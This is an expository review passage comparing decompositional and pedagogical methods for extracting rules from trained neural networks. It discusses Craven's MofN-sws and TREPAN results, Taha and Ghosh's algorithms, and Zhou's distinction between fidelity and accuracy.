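Exact conversion needs neither assumption. In the two-unit example, the size of h1's activation matters as well as whether it is active, and the rule is correct even though neither unit represents a particular concept. Once a method has eliminated the hidden units by substitution, their meaning doesn't affect whether the rules are correct. Their meaning still matters to people who want to read the intermediate rules, as biologists could with KBANN's "minus35". It may also affect how many rules a method needs, since describing a concept spread over many units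 takes many single-unit conditions.

The exclusive-or experiment offers some indirect evidence for the argument. ECLAIRE's rules rarely tested anything except the two relevant inputs, while many of DeepRED's relied on the irrelevant ones. El Mekkaoui and colleagues would expect this difference, because DeepRED describes units one at a time while ECLAIRE describes combinations of them. But DeepRED also builds one approximation on another, which could produce the same result even in a network whose units all had clear meanings.

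El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that methods that learn a simple model from the network's predictions suit deep networks best, though they warn that the model may describe the network incompletely or inaccurately. Hailesilassie had recommended pedagogical methods in 2016 because the number of hidden layers does not affect them.

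## What each family could guarantee and at what cost

Hailesilassie's reason for recommending pedagogical methods does not show that they describe a given network better. Few researchers have tested this by running pedagogical and decompositional methods on the same trained networks. Craven did so in 1996 with two of his own programs, the decompositional MofN-sws, which extracts m-of-n rules unit by unit, and the pedagogical TREPAN.

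### MofN-sws against TREPAN

Craven used the NETtalk and promoter data with tenfold cross-validation. For each training set he chose a network with 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 hidden units and trained it with soft weight-sharing. He then ran both programs on the same networks. If anything, this favoured MofN-sws, because soft weight-sharing was meant to group the weights for it.

| | Accuracy, NETtalk | Accuracy, promoters | Fidelity, NETtalk | Fidelity, promoters |
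|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 87.0% | 92.1% | – | – |
| MofN-sws | 83.0% | 88.9% | 91.5% | 89.3% |
| TREPAN | 84.8% | 89.1% | 92.1% | 91.7% |

TREPAN scored higher in all four comparisons, but only its lead in fidelity on promoters was significant. Because the promoter problem has two classes, the figures also determine how many of the networks' mistakes each description repeated. TREPAN's trees repeated about two thirds of them and the MofN-sws rules about half. The networks made only about 37 mistakes on the 468 sequences, so the difference is roughly five sequences.

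The counting method determines which description is shorter. Craven converted each tree into one rule per leaf, which repeats the root test in every rule. He therefore also counted the feature references in the tree itself, where each test appears once.

| | Rules, NETtalk | Rules, promoters | Conditions in rules, NETtalk | Conditions in rules, promoters | Feature references, NETtalk | Feature references, promoters |
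|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MofN-sws | 17.5 | 8.2 | 662 | 120 | 662 | 120 |
| TREPAN | 15.2 | 6.7 | 337 | 218 | 72 | 120 |

On NETtalk, TREPAN's description was shorter than that of MofN-sws by either count, even if the true figure for MofN-sws is 616 rather than 662. On promoters, the two descriptions were equally long as TREPAN presents them, but TREPAN's was longer once converted to rules.

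NETtalk also revealed a problem with methods that treat each output unit separately, since a case may match the rules for several classes or for none. Craven had to order the MofN-sws rules to minimize false positives on the training set, and add a default class. TREPAN uses only the network's final class, so it needs neither step.

Craven concluded that TREPAN was superior. For fidelity his results support this on one problem out of two, and for accuracy on neither.

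### Taha and Ghosh's three algorithms

Taha and Ghosh presented one pedagogical and two decompositional algorithms in *Symbolic interpretation of artificial neural networks* (1999). The pedagogical one, BIO-RE, works on any type of network but requires binary inputs. It tries every combination of inputs and forms rules from the network's outputs. This takes 1,024 queries for ten inputs and more than a billion for thirty.

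The other two, Partial-RE and Full-RE, require a single hidden layer of sigmoidal units. Partial-RE sorts each unit's positive and negative weights by size and extracts the most important rules, at a level of detail the user can adjust. Full-RE also accepts continuous inputs. It divides each one into intervals and uses linear programming to find the combinations that push a hidden unit's activation above a threshold. Both programs give each rule a certainty factor, a number indicating how active the unit is when the rule applies. They then combine the rules to eliminate the hidden units.

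Corbett-Clark, reviewing Taha and Ghosh's 1996 papers, reports tests on three problems: artificial data generated from six rules, iris flowers and breast cancer. Having to convert the inputs to binary values hurt BIO-RE's performance. The two decompositional algorithms produced small sets of accurate rules that compared favourably with those from NeuroRule, C4.5 and KT.

BIO-RE's disadvantage came mainly from its binary inputs rather than from ignoring the weights, so this result is weak evidence for decompositional methods. If each of the four measurements of an iris becomes one on-off input, only 16 combinations are possible, and no rule can separate flowers of different species that share the same four values. TREPAN also ignores the weights, but it can choose its own thresholds on real-valued features. All three of Taha and Ghosh's algorithms end by ordering the rules for the best performance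 on the training data, which serves accuracy more than fidelity.

Later comparisons did not settle the question either. ECLAIRE clearly outperformed a simple pedagogical method only on the exclusive-or problem, and Al Iqbal's figures for HERETIC and TREPAN contradict one another. Unlike C5.0, the exact conversion by Nguyen and colleagues always matched the network, but their networks had only ten hidden units.

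### Do rules built from the weights explain more?

Alexander and Mozer considered the conversion of single units into symbols a promising way to understand why a network makes a given decision. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. A network reaches its answer through its units, so an account of how it does so must describe them.
2. Rules built from the weights describe the units correctly.
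3. People can understand the resulting rules.

Two small networks illustrate the first premise. Each has three on-off inputs and two hidden units:

| | h1 is on if | h2 is on if | Network predicts y if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | x1 and x2 | x3 | h1 or h2 |
| Network B | x1 or x3 | x2 or x3 | h1 and h2 |

Both networks predict y exactly when x3 is true or x1 and x2 are both true, so comparing their outputs on any inputs cannot distinguish them. But if someone switches off h2, network A still predicts y whenever x1 and x2 are both true, while network B never predicts y. An engineer who wants to modify either network needs to know this, and rules for the individual units show it.

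Most decompositional methods, however, finish by removing the hidden units from the rules by substitution, as KT does in its fourth step. After this substitution and some simplification, networks A and B have identical rules, which no longer show how each network works. The advantage in explanation therefore belongs only to methods that keep the intermediate rules, as Towell and Shavlik did with KBANN's "minus35" and "minus10".

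Whether the rules describe the units correctly depends on the method. Corbett-Clark objects that most decompositional methods replace sigmoids with step functions and alter the weights, which changes what the network computes by an unknown amount. He considers such methods new learning algorithms based on a network, and does not accept them as explanations of the original one. He cites a 1991 proof that a network of sigmoidal units can compute some Boolean functions that a network of threshold units with the same layout cannot. If a network has learned such a function, no adjustment of the weights and thresholds would make the threshold version agree with it on every input.

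Bologna avoided the problem in 1996 by building networks whose hidden units are either on or off. Each hidden unit receives only one input, so it translates directly into a condition such as "age is above 50". Backpropagation does not work with step functions, which have no useful slope, so he trained the networks by simulated annealing, a search that tries random changes and gradually becomes stricter about accepting bad ones. The rules could match these networks exactly, but there were often many of them. Bologna reduced the sets to between 5 and 30 rules by running C4.5 on the outputs of the hidden units. Accuracy was comparable to a standard network's, but the rules no longer always agreed with the network they were extracted from.

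The strongest evidence against the third premise is distributed representation. Craven cites Weigend (1994), who found that trained networks often represent a set of features with a larger number of hidden units, so even correct rules for single units may not match any feature the network has learned.

When the inside of the network matters, a pedagogical method may still be able to describe it. TREPAN could describe a single hidden unit, or treat a group of units as one concept when the individual units mean little on their own. This requires access to the activations but not the weights. Craven did not test the idea.

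### Are a network's answers enough?

The argument for pedagogical methods is that they can describe any model, because they need only its outputs, and that their descriptions depend on what the network computes rather than how many units it has.

A method that describes each unit can produce more rules for a larger network even when the network's answers are the same. If we copy every hidden unit and halve all the weights leaving the originals and the copies, the network has twice as many hidden units but gives exactly the same answers. TREPAN would grow the same tree from the same queries, while a method that describes each unit would produce a second set of rules for the copies. Craven had observed the same kind of growth in the rule sets of local methods.

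Even a small network can need thousands of rules. Thrun's robot-arm network had five hidden units, and 10,000 rules still left about a sixth of its input space uncovered. Filer and Austin had the same difficulty in 1996 with a method that searches for rules in the form of boxes in the input space and proves them by interval analysis. On a problem with two inputs, their 947 rules were 88% accurate, against 96% for the network. On another with four inputs, they needed about 2,000 rules to come close to the network's accuracy, and reducing these to about 60 lowered the rules' accuracy by roughly 20%.

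Both methods use the weights to prove their rules, but the rules describe only inputs and outputs, so the methods are a fair test of the claim about size. Corbett-Clark notes that decompositional methods that also produce box-shaped rules covered most of the data with far fewer of them. He attributes the difference to a trade-off between guaranteeing that the rules agree with the network and covering as many cases as possible. This explanation fits the robot arm's many small rules near the boundary.

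Access to a model's outputs is also of limited use without knowledge of which inputs are realistic. On Craven's telephone data, extra queries made TREPAN's trees less faithful, probably because some of the queries described telephone lines that could not exist.

Querying a network can still yield an exact description if the function it computes has a known form. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks* (2022) uses the exact learning model, in which a learner asks a teacher questions until it has identified a target exactly. Here the teacher is the network and the target is a set of Horn rules, which are conjunctive rules with at most one conclusion. The questions may leave some facts unknown, such as whether an animal with wings is a horse. But a network need not follow any set of Horn rules, and learners of this kind usually also need to check whether their finished rules are right, which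 a network that can only classify one input at a time cannot confirm.

### Generality, scale and proof

Craven reviewed the available methods in 1996 and noticed that the most general ones, such as validity interval analysis (VIA), scaled worst. Alexander and Mozer's template method, by contrast, searches efficiently, but it requires sigmoidal units and discrete features and assumes that the network has learned local representations.

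This pattern may arise because methods save work by making assumptions about the network, which rule out networks that violate them. KT's smaller search, for example, depends on each input pushing a unit in only one direction, which may not hold for a whole network with hidden layers.

TREPAN seems to break the pattern, since it works on almost any classifier and its computation does not depend on the number of units. Comparing what the methods guarantee shows what it gave up:

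| Method | Works on | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT | discrete inputs, units that act as switches | valid rules for each unit, before the final shortening | exponential search |
| Alexander and Mozer's templates | discrete inputs, sigmoidal units | the template closest to the weights | rules may disagree with the unit |
| VIA | continuous, monotonic transfer functions | every accepted rule is valid | very many rules |
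| EC-DT | rectified linear units | exact agreement | exponential growth of the tree |
| DEDEC | feed-forward networks | none | the ranking may drop an input that matters |
| TREPAN | any model with a list of features and a class | none for inputs it has not tried | fidelity limited by the size of the tree |

TREPAN had to give up proof to be general, because proving a rule about a large region usually requires the network's weights. But giving up proof does not explain why TREPAN scales, since Saito and Nakano's method also used only the network's answers and proved nothing, yet its search was exponential in the length of the rules. TREPAN also stopped at a chosen size and accepted whatever disagreement with the network remained, so its fidelity on Craven's six tasks ranged from 89% to 97%. Craven points out that none of the earlier methods gave the user this control over the balance between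 fidelity and length.

DEDEC, the clearest eclectic method, tries to reduce the number of queries without proving anything. Corbett-Clark reports that it found very simple and accurate rules for the MONK's problems and a mushroom problem, with three types of network. But both data sets were generated from rules, so short rules already existed, and the tests provide little evidence of how DEDEC would perform on harder problems.

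A pedagogical method can regain a guarantee by restricting its trees further, as Auer and colleagues' T2 algorithm does by allowing only two levels of tests. They compared T2 with C4.5 on 15 problems, learning directly from the data. T2 was more accurate on only five, and it did much worse on several others. In some of those cases, no two-level tree could express the target. The best small tree may still describe a network poorly, and T2's guarantee would not help a reader who needs a faithful description.

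Golea's hardness result favours neither family and, as Zhou reports, it also applies to learning rules directly from the data.

### Explaining a network or using it to find rules

Zhou distinguished extraction for networks from extraction using networks because of a problem he and his colleagues had in evaluating their own work. They had written a pedagogical program that extracts rules from committees of networks. One configuration produced rules with high fidelity but moderate accuracy, and another produced the reverse. The usual criteria, from the survey by Andrews and colleagues, required both fidelity and accuracy and gave no reason to prefer either configuration.

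Zhou argues that fidelity and accuracy must conflict wherever the network is wrong, because rules can correct a mistake only by disagreeing with the network. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 cases correctly in a two-class problem, and the rules get those 950 right and 30 of the other 50. Their accuracy is 98% and their fidelity 97%. Raising the fidelity to 100% would restore the 30 mistakes and lower the accuracy to 95%.

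Zhou proposes dropping fidelity when the goal is good rules, and dropping accuracy when the goal is to understand a particular network. In the second case, rules more accurate than the network are undesirable because they do not show how the network behaves.

How the methods compare depends on the goal. If the aim is good rules, MofN-sws and TREPAN showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy, and the objection to special training no longer applies. Methods that reshape the network can then do well. According to Corbett-Clark, Setiono's method of pruning and splitting hidden units reduced a network for splice junctions from 1,220 weights to 16 and extracted 16 rules. For sonar echoes from rocks and metal cylinders, it reduced a network from 186 weights to 15 and extracted eight rules. Both rule sets were about as accurate as the networks. Even so, Zhou would use a program such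 as C4.5 wherever it is more accurate than the network.

If the aim is to describe a network already in use, the network cannot be pruned and retrained. TREPAN is then a better choice than MofN-sws because it needs no special training and had higher fidelity on promoters. For a small network of rectified linear units, exact conversion is better than either, provided the reader can follow conditions on weighted sums.

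Zhou describes this second goal as understanding how a trained network works, but fidelity measures only whether the rules give the same answers as the network. The rule "y if x3, or if x1 and x2" has perfect fidelity to both network A and network B, although switching off the same hidden unit affects them differently. Readers can rely on fidelity to choose a method if they want to know what a network predicts, but to learn what its hidden units contribute, they also need rules for those units and a separate check that each rule agrees with the unit's activations.
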